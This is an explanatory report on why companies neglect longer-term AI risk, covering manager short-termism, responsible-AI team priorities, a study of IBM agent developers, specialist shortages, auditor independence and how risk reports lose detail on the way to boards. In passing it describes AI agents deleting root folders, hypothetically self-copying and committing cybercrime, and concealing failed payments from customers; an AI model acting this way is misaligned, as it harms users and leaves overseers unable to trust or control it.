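Career worries seemed to give managers more reason to meet earnings targets than bonuses did. Over three-quarters of respondents agreed that managers' outside reputation was a reason, and about 40% agreed that bonuses were. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." People may prefer not to admit that they are thinking of their bonus. But if the answers are honest, changing only a company's bonus scheme would leave much of the pressure in place.

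Technology firms were more willing to make these cuts: 90% might reduce discretionary spending, compared with 79% of other firms, and 72% might delay a project, compared with 53%. The technology group was small, so the exact gap is uncertain. Private ownership did not seem to remove the pressure, since 86% of private firms might cut discretionary spending, though there were fewer than 50 of them. An AI developer that stays off the stock market may therefore still face it.

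The survey is more than 20 years old, does not mention AI and had a response rate of about 10%. It asked executives what they would do in hypothetical situations. Graham and colleagues think the true figures may be higher, because few people like to admit to harming their own company. Most of the executives thought they were making the right choice, given how sharply share prices fall when a company misses a target. The sacrifices were also mostly small. Small cuts can still matter for a task such as planning for 2035, which already has a small budget and has no deadline that would make it harder to cut.

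Corporate Board Member's *Shareholder Pressure, AI And Economic Volatility Erode Long-Term Planning, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that only 19% of public-company directors said their boards carried out scenario planning based on five-year assumptions, although 71% said their boards held special sessions on long-term strategy. Many boards evidently discuss long-term strategy without working through specific scenarios, and a general strategy discussion is unlikely to cover the possibility of an AI system escaping control in 2031.

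In one survey, directors complained that shareholders' demands for short-term results distracted them from strategy. They also blamed tariffs, changing regulations and the speed of AI. These other three explanations have little to do with incentives. They make the future harder to predict, so a board may avoid a five-year scenario because it expects to get it wrong. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which promotes long-term company management, was a partner in the survey, and the published account gives no sample size.

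Long-range discussions were somewhat more common at private companies, where 86% reported holding them. But three-quarters of these companies' chief executives had a sale, stock-market listing or private equity deal in mind. One former chief executive described private equity owners who plan to exit in three and a half or four years. Like the manager in the example, such owners would be gone before year 8, so they would have little reason to overrule the manager's decision.

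### Harms for which the market rewards care

Companies spend heavily on making AI reliable, often without being forced to. Customers leave a product that fails them, a bad reputation reduces sales, and injured people can sue. Trout accepts that these pressures work well for some accidents, and sorts accidents by who suffers and how often they happen. The examples below are Trout's.

| Kind of harm | Example | How strongly the market rewards care |
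|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent, to customers | A user follows bad advice from a chatbot | Strongly: customers notice and can change supplier |
| Large and rare, to customers | A coding agent puts a fault into a platform and causes widespread shutdowns | Partly: business customers care, but cannot easily judge the risk beforehand |
| Small and frequent, to outsiders | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work | Mainly through lawsuits, since the customer may not mind |
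| Large and rare, to outsiders | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes | Weakly: no customer is choosing on this basis, and the damage may exceed what the company can pay |

Competition makes developers work harder to reduce false statements by chatbots. These errors make businesses reluctant to use AI for important tasks, so a developer that eliminated them would win many customers. In this case, safety and product quality are almost the same thing. The same is true of a wrong payment at the invented bank, because the customer complains within days and the bank has to correct it.

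By contrast, customers cannot see that the bank depends on the same model as its rivals, and this dependence causes no trouble in an ordinary year. A bank that pays to keep a second supplier ready will also have higher costs than the others. Many longer-term AI risks, including loss of control, share these features.

A large enough company might still buy protection against such risks out of self-interest. In the safeguard example, at a 12% discount rate, the purchase is worthwhile once the company itself stands to lose just under $5 billion, including future profits. A developer that expected a disaster to cost it $10 billion in lost business would value the safeguard at about $40 million, even if it never compensated victims. In this respect, the richest developers have better incentives than the start-ups competing with them.

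But a company's reputation depends partly on what its rivals do. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. Trout expects an AI disaster to have a similar effect. A careless developer would then bear only part of the losses it caused, and even a careful developer could lose its business. The nuclear operators eventually began to inspect one another's plants, but only after they had seen from the accident how much they could lose.

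## How do product teams choose which AI risks to work on?

If incentives favour immediate AI goals, the effect should show up in product teams, whose managers and engineers decide every few weeks what to build, test and leave for later. Researchers have studied these choices mainly through responsible AI work, which covers issues such as fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. Most of this work concerns harm that AI can do now.

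Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies for *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in several fields, and followed citations until they found no new papers. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and only two included controlled experiments. The evidence therefore consists almost entirely of what people told researchers about their jobs.

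More than 120 of the papers, about three-quarters, mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This does not mean that three-quarters of companies do so. Many of the interviewees also did responsible AI work, and few people in any department think their own gets too much money. It would help to know whether staff who work on security or accessibility complain as much.

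The studies also come mostly from Western companies. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share that included Americans (about 80% in one passage, 38% in another), but only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Several studies of Asian practitioners described companies that put innovation ahead of ethics, so a more balanced sample might not show companies giving ethics more weight. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of this kind.

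### Deadlines that belong to someone else

In many of the studies, responsible AI specialists had to work within the timelines and budgets of the teams building the model or product. Some could make only superficial checks for bias and said they would have looked deeper with more time.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight American technology companies in 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). Product teams usually had goals for the next two weeks to three months, while the ethics specialists wanted to plan much further ahead. Teams tended to postpone ethics projects repeatedly if they took a long time or did not appear in the teams' formal goals.

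Repeated reviews can stop a long project even if it is likely to pass each one. Suppose a nine-month project needs approval every quarter and has a 70% chance each time. Its chance of passing all three reviews is only 34%, whereas a six-week feature needs approval only once.

Specialists also had more freedom to measure a problem than to fix it, because a fix may delay the launch or make the product worse at something else. One company added a fairness measure to the system its engineers used to compare versions of a product, but an interviewee said that getting people to act on the measure was harder. Poor communication cannot fully explain this difficulty, because the engineers could already see the result.

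Another interviewee joined a major launch three months before release to help fix problems. The interviewee summarised their instructions, in part, as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Not all specialists thought they should have the final say. Many saw their job as giving product teams accurate information. One was frustrated that teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

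### Why possible harms lose to measurable gains

Product teams can put a number on what a new feature should achieve, but specialists who warn of a possible harm usually cannot do the same for their advice. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees contrasted such warnings with a promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric by the end of Q3". Specialists can also rarely show afterwards that their advice prevented anything.

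*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes specialists who tried to invent measures of ethics or fairness. Many found this inherently difficult, and it took time they could have spent making products safer. Without such measures, their companies continued by default to favour product changes that increased engagement, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

Ethics teams can become short-sighted for the same reason. The teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study often chose problems that affected the most widely used products, were easy to fix, or had already become crises in the press. These choices helped them show results and win support, which they needed because their positions were insecure. Several interviewees had been laid off, and one said a team's work could be "wiped out overnight".

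Deng and colleagues found that companies often assign engineers to core model development first and leave few for responsible AI. The engineers who do this work take on extra duties and burn out, and some of their colleagues choose projects with more resources. Leaders often push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch.

Start-ups find it even harder to work on AI risks than large companies, which tend to have dedicated teams. People in small companies told researchers that they understood why they should test for bias or make a model's decisions explainable, but that keeping the company alive left little room for it. This fits the economic argument that a firm takes less care when its main worry is running out of cash.

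People outside ethics teams also complain of haste. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations already used AI in their core business, including staff in IT, data analysis, marketing and customer support. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks, and six said they lacked the time or resources to test for and reduce bias. Few had a specialist budget to defend by raising these concerns, but the researchers found them through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

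### Improvements since 2023

Responsible AI work has also become more organised. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many developers did not test for fairness. Others found bias by accident, or looked for it only after a public complaint. Studies published since 2023 describe companies with established testing procedures, and some teams now examine their data for bias while still deciding what the system should do.

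Record-keeping has changed in a similar way. Developers used to choose whether to document how they had built and tested a model, and their employers rarely rewarded them for it. Some companies now consider the quality of documentation when they judge an employee's performance. Many have also replaced voluntary principles with compulsory checklists, internal audits and reviews before release. Some ask users to help find faults, but usually late in development, after the team has settled the main features.

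Part of this improvement could come from who took part in the research. As companies created specialist jobs, researchers could interview more specialists, whose employers were probably better organised than most. Emmanuelle Vaast largely avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They reported that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

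Despite greater awareness, papers from 2024 and 2025 still report far fewer staff for responsible AI than for core development, and some practitioners worry that the new paperwork will become a box-ticking exercise. However, a company that already reviews every product before release could use that review to ask about longer-term risk, such as what happens when the underlying model becomes more capable, without creating a new process.

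### How 35 developers at IBM ranked the risks of AI agents

Most of the studies in the review concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications. A more recent paper, *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), reports interviews with 35 IBM developers, each from a different team, who were building AI agents.

Each developer first filled in a questionnaire. From a list of eight principles, they chose the three of most concern for their product, then rated how relevant the associated risks were. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random. In an hour-long interview, the developer ranked these five by importance, explained the ranking, and then discussed the causes and consequences of one risk the team had tried to reduce.

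| Effect | What developers mentioned | Number out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a risk's priority | Harm to the quality of the agent's work | 14 |
| Raised a risk's priority | Loss of users' trust, or a product that is hard to use | 13 |
| Raised a risk's priority | Severe failures after release | 12 |
| Raised a risk's priority | Legal or financial penalties for breaking rules | 11 |
| Raised a risk's priority | Clients' concerns or current business goals | 9 |
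| Discouraged work on risks | Engineering cost | 22 |
| Discouraged work on risks | Limited ownership of the risk | 15 |
| Discouraged work on risks | Lost performance | 12 |
| Discouraged work on risks | Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Discouraged work on risks | Time pressure | 9 |

The numbers show how many developers raised each point in conversation. The other 13 may also have faced engineering costs without mentioning them.

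Engineering work continues after launch, because attackers find new ways to trick an agent and the team has to update its defences. Time pressure came up less than half as often as engineering work, but the two overlap because extra engineering takes time. Many safeguards also reduce performance by restricting what the agent can do. One developer said of limits on an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

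Ownership was a problem because several teams often contribute to one agent. One developer depended on another team's tool that had a security weakness, but fixing it was not a priority for that team. Another developer said the organisation was responsible if an agent still behaved unpredictably after the technical work, which leaves open who in the organisation should deal with it.

Developers considered more than how easy a risk was to address. One gave high priority to leaks of confidential data because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Fourteen developers worried less about a risk if they trusted the underlying technology. One of them was less concerned about agents misusing their tools because larger models no longer made that mistake. This reasoning works for errors that become rarer as models improve, but it could mislead a team about dangers that grow with capability, such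 as an agent becoming better at hiding what it has done.

One developer of an IT agent ranked the exploitation of trust last of five risks, describing it as "much longer along the road map, not right now". The questionnaire defined this risk as attackers getting past the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts of a system, which can happen to a product already in use. The team was therefore postponing a present-day security problem, and the remark is not evidence of what the team thought about far more capable AI.

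### Risks that never reached the ranking

The 35 developers most often chose the principles of performance and testing (24) and transparency and explainability (20). Three chose the principle that covers lost jobs, and only two chose the one that covers misaligned actions, which include agents using deception to reach a goal.

Fairness also had only two supporters, although biased decisions already cause harm. Developers therefore seem to have cared more about how directly a risk affected the product than about how soon it might cause harm. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put product risks ahead of wider social ones, such as job losses and threats to users' privacy. Their results support this better for jobs than for privacy, since 18 developers chose privacy and security, and 14 mentioned the risk of agents leaking personal or confidential information.

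The ranking exercise cannot show that developers considered misaligned actions unimportant. Each developer ranked five risks, which the researchers drew from those linked to the principles that developer had chosen, so most had no chance to rank misaligned actions. The only developer who ranked them put them second.

Some developers had nevertheless encountered simple forms of the problem. Eight worried that agents would break the rules they were given. One team's agent had been flagged by the company's cybersecurity staff for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer. Teams responded by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting agents' tools or making actions reversible.

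The same measures would help to contain a more capable agent, so ordinary product work can provide some protection against longer-term risk, as long as the danger already threatens the product. But the protection may not last. If human approval slows an agent down and the next model makes fewer obvious mistakes, a team under pressure to improve performance has a reason to drop the approval step.

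All of this evidence comes from IBM, which had an AI ethics board and its own governance software, so developers elsewhere may have less support. Lee and colleagues also recruited only people who had already worked on reducing the risks of agents, and who were probably more aware of those risks than most. For either reason, the typical team could be paying less attention to risk than the study implies.

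### How leaders justify the spending

A product team's priorities depend partly on the reasons its leaders accept for spending money. For *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (2025), Bergamaschi Ganapini, Berente and colleagues interviewed 34 managers from various industries about how they justified spending on AI governance. Some appealed to values, saying that the company should do the right thing or live up to its identity. Others gave instrumental reasons, saying that the spending would help the company comply with the law, manage risk or sell more.

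Instrumental reasons led to specific actions with measurable results, but managers who relied on them alone risked thinking only about the short term. Appeals to values had a longer-term focus and encouraged executives to get involved, but often didn't produce a clear plan. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of argument.

The invented bank shows why this could help. A manager who wants to keep enough trained staff to run the payment service by hand could say that the bank owes its customers a dependable service. The finance chief may agree and still not know how many people to pay for. If the manager adds that a three-day stoppage would leave 100,000 payments unmade, the bank can start to work out how many it needs. But someone must first think about a stoppage, and a manager concerned only with this year's returns might never do that.

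The recommendation is untested. The published account is a two-page summary that omits how many managers used each argument. Two of the five researchers work for IBM, which sells AI governance software. Interviews also cannot show whether managers spent the money for the reasons they gave or came up with those reasons afterwards.

Experiments can come closer to identifying a cause. UNSW Business School's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes four experiments by Sam Kirshner and Jessica Lawson, with more than 400 participants in total. Participants read about a company that had to choose between the performance of its AI and qualities such as fairness or explainability. In one version, the company was striving to become a leader and one of the largest firms in digital marketing and retail. In another, it wanted to keep its position as a well-regarded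 firm in the same business.

People who read about the ambitious company were more willing to compromise on responsible AI. Those who read about the company protecting its position were more likely to delay a system and deal with possible ethical problems first, even under competitive pressure. Participants who read about the ambitious company also cared less about whether its AI was inclusive and avoided unfair discrimination. Kirshner and Lawson suggest that one compromise may make the next easier to accept.

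The participants chose for an imaginary company, with no bonus or job at stake. UNSW Business School's account does not give the size of the effects, so they may be small. The two descriptions also differ in more than one way, since one emphasises size and leadership and the other reputation. Even so, the results suggest that a company can influence decisions about AI by how it describes its aims, even without paying bonuses, though they do not show that a cautious goal makes people look further ahead.

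### From present-day harms to longer-term risk

Longer-term risks often lack the features that led the IBM developers to act. For example, the risk that several banks' AI agents could fail at the same time does not make this year's service worse, and no single product team is responsible for it.

If product teams struggle to make time for fairness, which has recognised tests and in many countries laws behind it, they will probably spend less time on a danger that has neither. But a company could sensibly tell product teams to concentrate on current faults and give longer-term risks to a risk office or a research group with its own budget. Interviews with product developers alone would then make the company look more short-sighted than it is.

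Frontier developers are the most likely to have such groups, and researchers have studied them least. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether findings from older kinds of AI apply to companies building large general-purpose models. They call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where development is fast and the stakes are high, but outside researchers struggle to get access to the people who do the work.

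## Do organisations lack the people to plan for AI risk?

A product team with time to study longer-term risk would still need people who know how to do it. Testers find out what a model can do, including things its developer did not intend. Security specialists protect the model and the systems it can reach. Lawyers and auditors work out which rules apply and check whether the organisation follows them.

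Fewer people can connect all this to a business decision. At the invented bank, a tester might discover that an agent sometimes hides failed payments, and a lawyer might know who would be liable. Someone has to turn those facts into advice executives can use, such as limiting the agent to payments under $200 until engineers find the cause.

Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) say in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* that employers need AI governance staff who understand AI, have experience of risk and compliance, and can turn laws into workable policies. Large companies can divide these duties among several people, while small ones look for one person who can do them all. The report comes from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that offers training and certification, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The job is still taking shape; Casovan introduced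 the IAPP's list of standard roles and skills, in *AI Governance Skills Framework*, only in September 2026.

### Why a shortage shortens the horizon

An organisation with too few specialists tends to assign them first to work with a deadline. Suppose the bank has four people who can test AI agents, and together they work 6,000 hours a year. Each launch takes 800 hours, and incidents take 1,500 hours a year. If the bank launches five products, the team has 500 hours left for longer-term risk. A sixth launch would use up those hours and leave the team 300 hours short.

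A fifth specialist would add 1,500 hours, enough to quadruple the time for longer-term risk. But the bank could use those hours for nearly two more launches instead.

*SANS Research* (2026), from the security training company SANS Institute, draws on almost 1,000 practitioners, leaders and human resources staff. Rob Lee, the institute's chief of research, said that people were too busy running today's operations to develop new abilities. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 79% of security chiefs said their employers expected them to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* (2026).

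Many organisations also give AI governance to people who already have another job. In the IAPP survey, privacy teams (22%) and legal and compliance teams (22%) most often had the main responsibility, while security teams had it in only 5% of organisations. ISACA's *State of Privacy 2026* (2026), which surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals, found a median privacy team of five, down from eight a year earlier. Different people may have answered each year, which could explain some of the fall. The report also describes technical posts as harder to fill. A team of five that takes on AI as an extra duty will probably start with what the law requires this year.

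### What employers say they lack

In a spring 2024 IAPP survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, 23.5% said finding qualified AI professionals was part of the challenge of delivering AI. The figure is more than two years old, and some of these respondents may have needed engineers to build products, not specialists in risk. About twice as many, 49%, said people in their organisation did not understand its obligations on AI governance, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). An organisation might solve that problem by training its existing staff.

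Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, asked senior executives at 1,000 companies worldwide about specific skills. For each of four kinds of work, about 20% said they had too few people: securing AI systems, reducing technical risks, handling law and regulation, and setting governance strategy. A larger share, 32%, reported a shortage in human-centred design, which means building systems around the people who use them.

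The survey asked whether companies had enough people for current demands, which may explain why these numbers seem low. A company that does nothing about longer-term risk needs nobody to work on it, so it can truthfully report no shortage. Executives also have little reason to hire if they believe that developers of the underlying models, not the organisations using them, should reduce the risks of generative AI, as some 88% of the companies did.

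The same survey gives a reason to doubt that staff shortages are the main problem. On average, companies had fully introduced only about 35% of the safeguards relevant to the risks they had identified, so if most of them had enough people, something else was holding them back. But the executives may have overestimated their staff, and the survey left out companies with revenue below about $500 million, which probably find it harder to hire. Accenture, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, ran the study with Stanford University.

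Shortages look more serious in security. ISC2, an association of security professionals, surveyed 16,029 of them for its latest workforce study. Of these, 33% said their organisation lacked the resources to staff its team adequately, and 29% said it could not afford people with the skills it needed (ISC2, 2025). MeriTalk reports that 59% saw critical or significant skills shortages in their team. According to Verdict's *Filling in the cybersecurity resource gap with AI*, 41% named AI as a skill in demand, more than any other skill. Yet 55% thought they had the right staff to protect their organisation over the next two to three years.

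People may also hold the right job without knowing how to do it, which an executive who counts job titles would miss. In more than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even staff responsible for fairness, safety or privacy often lacked the expertise they needed. Some used every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each meant, then picked results that made the model look fair. Others tried to remove bias against women by deleting the data on sex, although a model can often infer sex from other details.

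Generative AI has widened the gaps in staff knowledge. A system that approves or rejects loans has two possible outputs, so a tester can compare approval rates between groups. A chatbot can produce an almost unlimited range of answers, and it is often unclear whom a bad answer would harm, so practitioners struggle to say what a fair output would be. Policy officers and user researchers told several research teams that these models were harder to understand than earlier ones. Many companies now build on a model that another company trained, so their own staff know less about how it works.

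### Scarcity or low priority?

Employers who cannot find specialists are likely to have unfilled posts and offer higher pay, while those who give the work low priority are likely to advertise few posts and spend little on training. Researchers have measured all of these, though mostly for AI or security staff in general.

Jobs requiring AI skills paid 56% more than comparable jobs in a 2025 PwC analysis, up from 25% a year earlier, according to SignalHire (2026), which sells contact details to recruiters. Competition for engineers who build products could explain that increase. SignalHire puts the pay of AI governance specialists at $95,000 to $175,000, below the $110,000 to $220,000 for AI product managers, and does not say how fast either is rising.

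Experienced security staff remain the hardest to recruit, and senior posts take the longest to fill, according to Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026). In March 2026, Lee of the SANS Institute found more than 2,500 advertisements for engineers who secure AI systems, a job that barely existed three years earlier.

Security vacancies have nevertheless fallen overall. American employers advertised 235,786 security jobs from January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026). *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) describes this as a four-year low, although compliance jobs made up a larger share of the total. A general shortage of people should have led to more advertisements, unless employers had given up on posts they could not fill. A lack of money is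 a likelier explanation. In ISC2's 2024 study, 39% of respondents blamed staff shortages on a lack of budget, and ASIS International reports that this had replaced the usual explanation.

Employers also advertise few jobs in AI governance. The compliance firm Axipro (2026) studied 3,519 AI job advertisements in eight EU countries and found about seven jobs building AI for every job governing it. The ratio was 16 to one in Sweden and 3.5 to one in Ireland. Health care and government administration each advertised only four governance jobs across all eight countries. Four is very few for health care, although nobody has established the right ratio and one specialist can review the work of many engineers.

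The IAPP (2025) survey shows an especially wide gap between organisations' stated need for staff and their efforts to recruit them. While 98% expected to need more people for AI governance within 12 months, and the average organisation expected to assign 9.8 people to it, only 8% were recruiting. If a shortage of candidates were the main obstacle, many more should have been trying to recruit and failing. Some of the other 92% may have planned to reassign existing staff, which the IAPP says is how companies usually begin. That can work if the staff receive training and give up some of their old duties.

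*From intent to action* (Economist Impact, 2026) reports on a late-2025 survey of 639 executives in London, New York, Singapore, Sydney and Tokyo about training and hiring. Kyocera Document Solutions, an office technology company, sponsored the research. Although 88% called developing AI skills a key source of competitive advantage, only 38% said they had a dedicated and sufficient budget for it. Nearly half said that fewer than 10% of their employees had received formal AI training in the previous year.

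The executives could each choose up to three barriers to matching their staff's skills to their AI plans. Their answers differed greatly by company size:

| Barrier | Fewer than 250 employees | 250 to 2,499 | 2,500 to 24,999 | 25,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition for skilled people | 51% | 59% | 81% | 85% |
| Too little money to hire AI specialists | 64% | 60% | 24% | 15% |
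| Nobody inside able to design and lead training | 62% | 45% | 32% | 28% |

The largest companies mostly have the money and compete for people who can plan for AI risk, but many small companies cannot afford to compete. A small company's post may therefore stay empty because the company cannot pay enough, even if it wants to fill the post and candidates exist.

The survey is weaker evidence of low priority at large companies than the 38% suggests, because only 4% of executives at the largest companies named too little money for training as a barrier. The training budget also covered all AI skills, including writing good instructions for a chatbot. About 79% of executives judged the return on AI training by employees' productivity, so even a generous budget might pay for little work on risk.

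Other evidence suggests that organisations do spend on some of this work. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 995 managers involved in training security teams in six countries, and 73% said their training budget had risen in the past year. Just over half named time and scheduling as the main barrier to effective training. Schellman (2026), which sells audits of AI governance, surveyed 525 American professionals and found that 90% of organisations had set aside money for AI governance, but only 44% had procedures for responding to AI incidents. Neither survey shows how much money was involved.

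Experienced specialists seem scarce, especially those who understand both AI and security, but scarcity is a poor explanation for why so few organisations advertise governance posts at all. Missing expertise and low priority often occur together. Deng and colleagues found missing expertise in more than 120 of 161 papers and low priority in more than 120, so at least 80 must report both.

Giving AI risk low priority can also create a shortage of specialists, since few people train for jobs that nobody offers. In the privacy field, demand for professionals grew exponentially after regulators began to require organisations to appoint qualified people, according to the IAPP. A company that looks for an AI risk specialist today may fail to find one partly because employers were not looking for them five years ago.

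### Who hires the experts

Frontier developers have recruited some of the best-known independent experts on the long-term effects of AI. Celia Ford, writing in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), lists several who moved in the first half of 2026. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academic jobs for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin joined Google DeepMind. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, became OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

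Pay is one reason experts join AI companies. The median salary of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics is between $80,000 and $124,000, depending on the subject, while an economist starting at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Experts may care even more about access, because outsiders cannot see the newest models or the decisions that shape them.

Ford argues that each of these experts is lost to non-profits and public research. That seems right for advice to governments and for public criticism of the companies, though many AI company employees still criticise their employers openly. But an expert inside a developer may have more influence on how it plans. The list also covers only a few prominent people, so it doesn't show how many experts have moved. The effect on an ordinary deployer, such as a regional bank, is probably small, because it was unlikely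 to hire a leading economist of AI anyway.

Non-profits face the more basic problem of attracting AI specialists. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI specialists and technology leaders, mostly at environmental organisations. Their employers could not match private-sector pay, and the innovation director of one humanitarian organisation described struggling to attract qualified AI engineers. As a result, people without specialist knowledge often had to judge which AI tools to buy. The same director worried that a system might overlook vulnerable groups, a fault an untrained buyer could easily miss. These organisations were competing for staff with private employers of every kind, so frontier developers are only part of the reason they struggle to hire.

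### Too few outside auditors

An organisation without its own experts could rely on outside experts. For example, it might trust a model it deploys because independent auditors had examined the company that made it. The auditors would need to understand how to test models, secure them and govern their use, and some audits would also need specialists in fields such as biological weapons.

Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Many experts also own shares in these developers, and former employees of a private company often cannot sell theirs quickly. An auditing firm that excluded all shareholders might not find enough qualified people, but if it used them freely, it would have auditors who gained when the company they were auditing did well.

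As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor own no shares directly in the company under audit, while other team members could own some if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left a developer could take on a narrow technical task but not run the audit. To enlarge the pool of auditors, they recommend a system of qualifications and extra training for university researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

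Recruitment by developers makes this harder. Ball, one of the paper's co-authors, worked at a think tank in January 2026 and was moving to OpenAI by June. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest work, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earned in fees. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and could benefit from demand for audits. The paper does not give a number for the shortage, and it recommends that companies and philanthropists pay for regular estimates of how much auditing the field can do.

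### Whether AI tools fill the gap

AI can already do some of specialists' work. In the SANS Institute survey, 49% of organisations said AI had reduced the time their security teams spent on manual analysis, and 48% reported gains from automating routine work. Only 16% had cut staff as a result. In principle, organisations that saved time and kept their staff could have used that time to plan for longer-term AI risks.

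Some of that time goes into checking the AI. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Over the past year, 65% had spent more time deciding when to trust its recommendations, and 63% had spent more time reviewing its output. Nearly nine in ten had seen an AI recommendation lead to a wrong outcome at their organisation. People who give AI more to do will check it more, so the extra checking does not show that AI wastes time overall. AI also improved quickly during that year, and newer tools may need less checking.

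Longer-term risks, such as an agent that may conceal its errors, pose an extra difficulty. The bank can use a second AI system to look for those errors, but a system built on the same model may have the same faults. The bank needs someone who knows enough to choose a system built on a different model and to test whether it catches errors that the bank has planted.

AI may also reduce the future supply of experienced people. Among organisations where security jobs had changed, 32% had cut analyst posts, where many future leaders would have learned their trade. In the ISC2 survey, 56% of professionals said AI had reduced the need for entry-level jobs, but 53% thought it was creating new ones. An employer that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of experienced staff appears years later and affects every employer in the field.

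Whether AI gives an organisation more time for longer-term risk also depends on how its leaders use the hours it saves. If a tool halved the bank's testing time for each launch, five launches would take 2,000 hours instead of 4,000. The four specialists would then have 2,500 hours a year for longer-term risk, five times as many as before. If the bank then doubled its launches to ten, the specialists would have only 500 hours again.

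## What is lost between technical staff and the board?

Specialists can help an organisation plan only if their findings reach the people who control budgets and release dates. At the invented bank, a tester who finds a fault in an AI agent might tell a team leader, who tells the product manager, who tells the security chief, who tells the board. If a concern has an 80% chance of getting through each of these four hand-offs, the board hears about 41% of concerns (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and at 90% it hears about 66%.

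Some filtering is necessary, since directors cannot deal with every fault. Managers also tend to pass on the most alarming problems, which the simple calculation does not account for. But a concern about more capable agents in 2030 rarely sounds alarming, and nobody has to act on it this week. If four successive managers each passed on news of an outage 95% of the time and a long-term concern 60% of the time, the board would hear of 81% of the outages and 13% of the long-term concerns.

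### How a concern changes on the way up

A concern can also reach the board in a form that no longer worries anyone. Suppose the tester deliberately makes 200 payments fail, and the agent hides three of the failures from the customer. That is a rate of 1.5%, but because the test is so small, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.3%. If 10,000 payments fail in an ordinary month, the agent might hide between about 30 and 430 of them.

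The team leader reports that the bank's agent conceals errors at a rate of 1.5% and leaves out the uncertainty range. The product manager writes that the rate is low, and the directors see a green square on a chart. Nobody has lied, but the directors cannot tell that the bank is unsure of the rate, or that the next model might conceal errors more often.

Many of the measures that boards see describe the past. SecureWorld's *The Board Meeting Is Working. Why the Governance Underneath It Isn't* (2026) reports on a survey by Pulse Security AI, a security vendor, of 42 security leaders, who said 49% of what they showed their boards concerned past events. About half described the severity of risks with labels such as high, medium and low, and only 3% (one or two people) gave estimates in dollars. Counts of past incidents can show whether existing controls work, but little about a danger that has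 not yet caused an incident. The bank's hidden failures would not appear in these counts until customers complained.

Boards also spend little time on cyber risk. SecurityBrief's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026) describes a study of data from 663 security chiefs in North America by IANS, a security research and advisory firm, with the recruitment firm Artico Search and The CAP Group. Only 25% said board discussions of cyber risk lasted more than 30 minutes. A board that holds four half-hour discussions a year has two hours in total to cover all cyber risks, from ransomware to AI agents.

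Directors who don't know how a test works are unlikely to notice when a report omits the range. The Chartered Governance Institute's *AI adoption is outpacing governance oversight, new research finds* describes boards as fairly aware of AI but not confident about challenging its output. Many also could not see where staff were using AI informally. The institute offers AI training, and its published summary gives no sample size.

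Staff may also keep quiet because they expect to be blamed. A third of the security leaders in the Pulse survey said their own legal exposure affected what they told the board, and 48% had no private session in which to raise a disagreement with management. In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey of 650 security chiefs, 78% worried about their own liability for security incidents. But a security chief who fears a lawsuit also has a reason to put warnings in writing. More junior staff have less legal exposure but depend on their manager for promotion.

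### The night before the Challenger launch

One of the best-documented failures of this kind happened at NASA. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals (O-rings) in a joint of one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs how NASA decided to launch.

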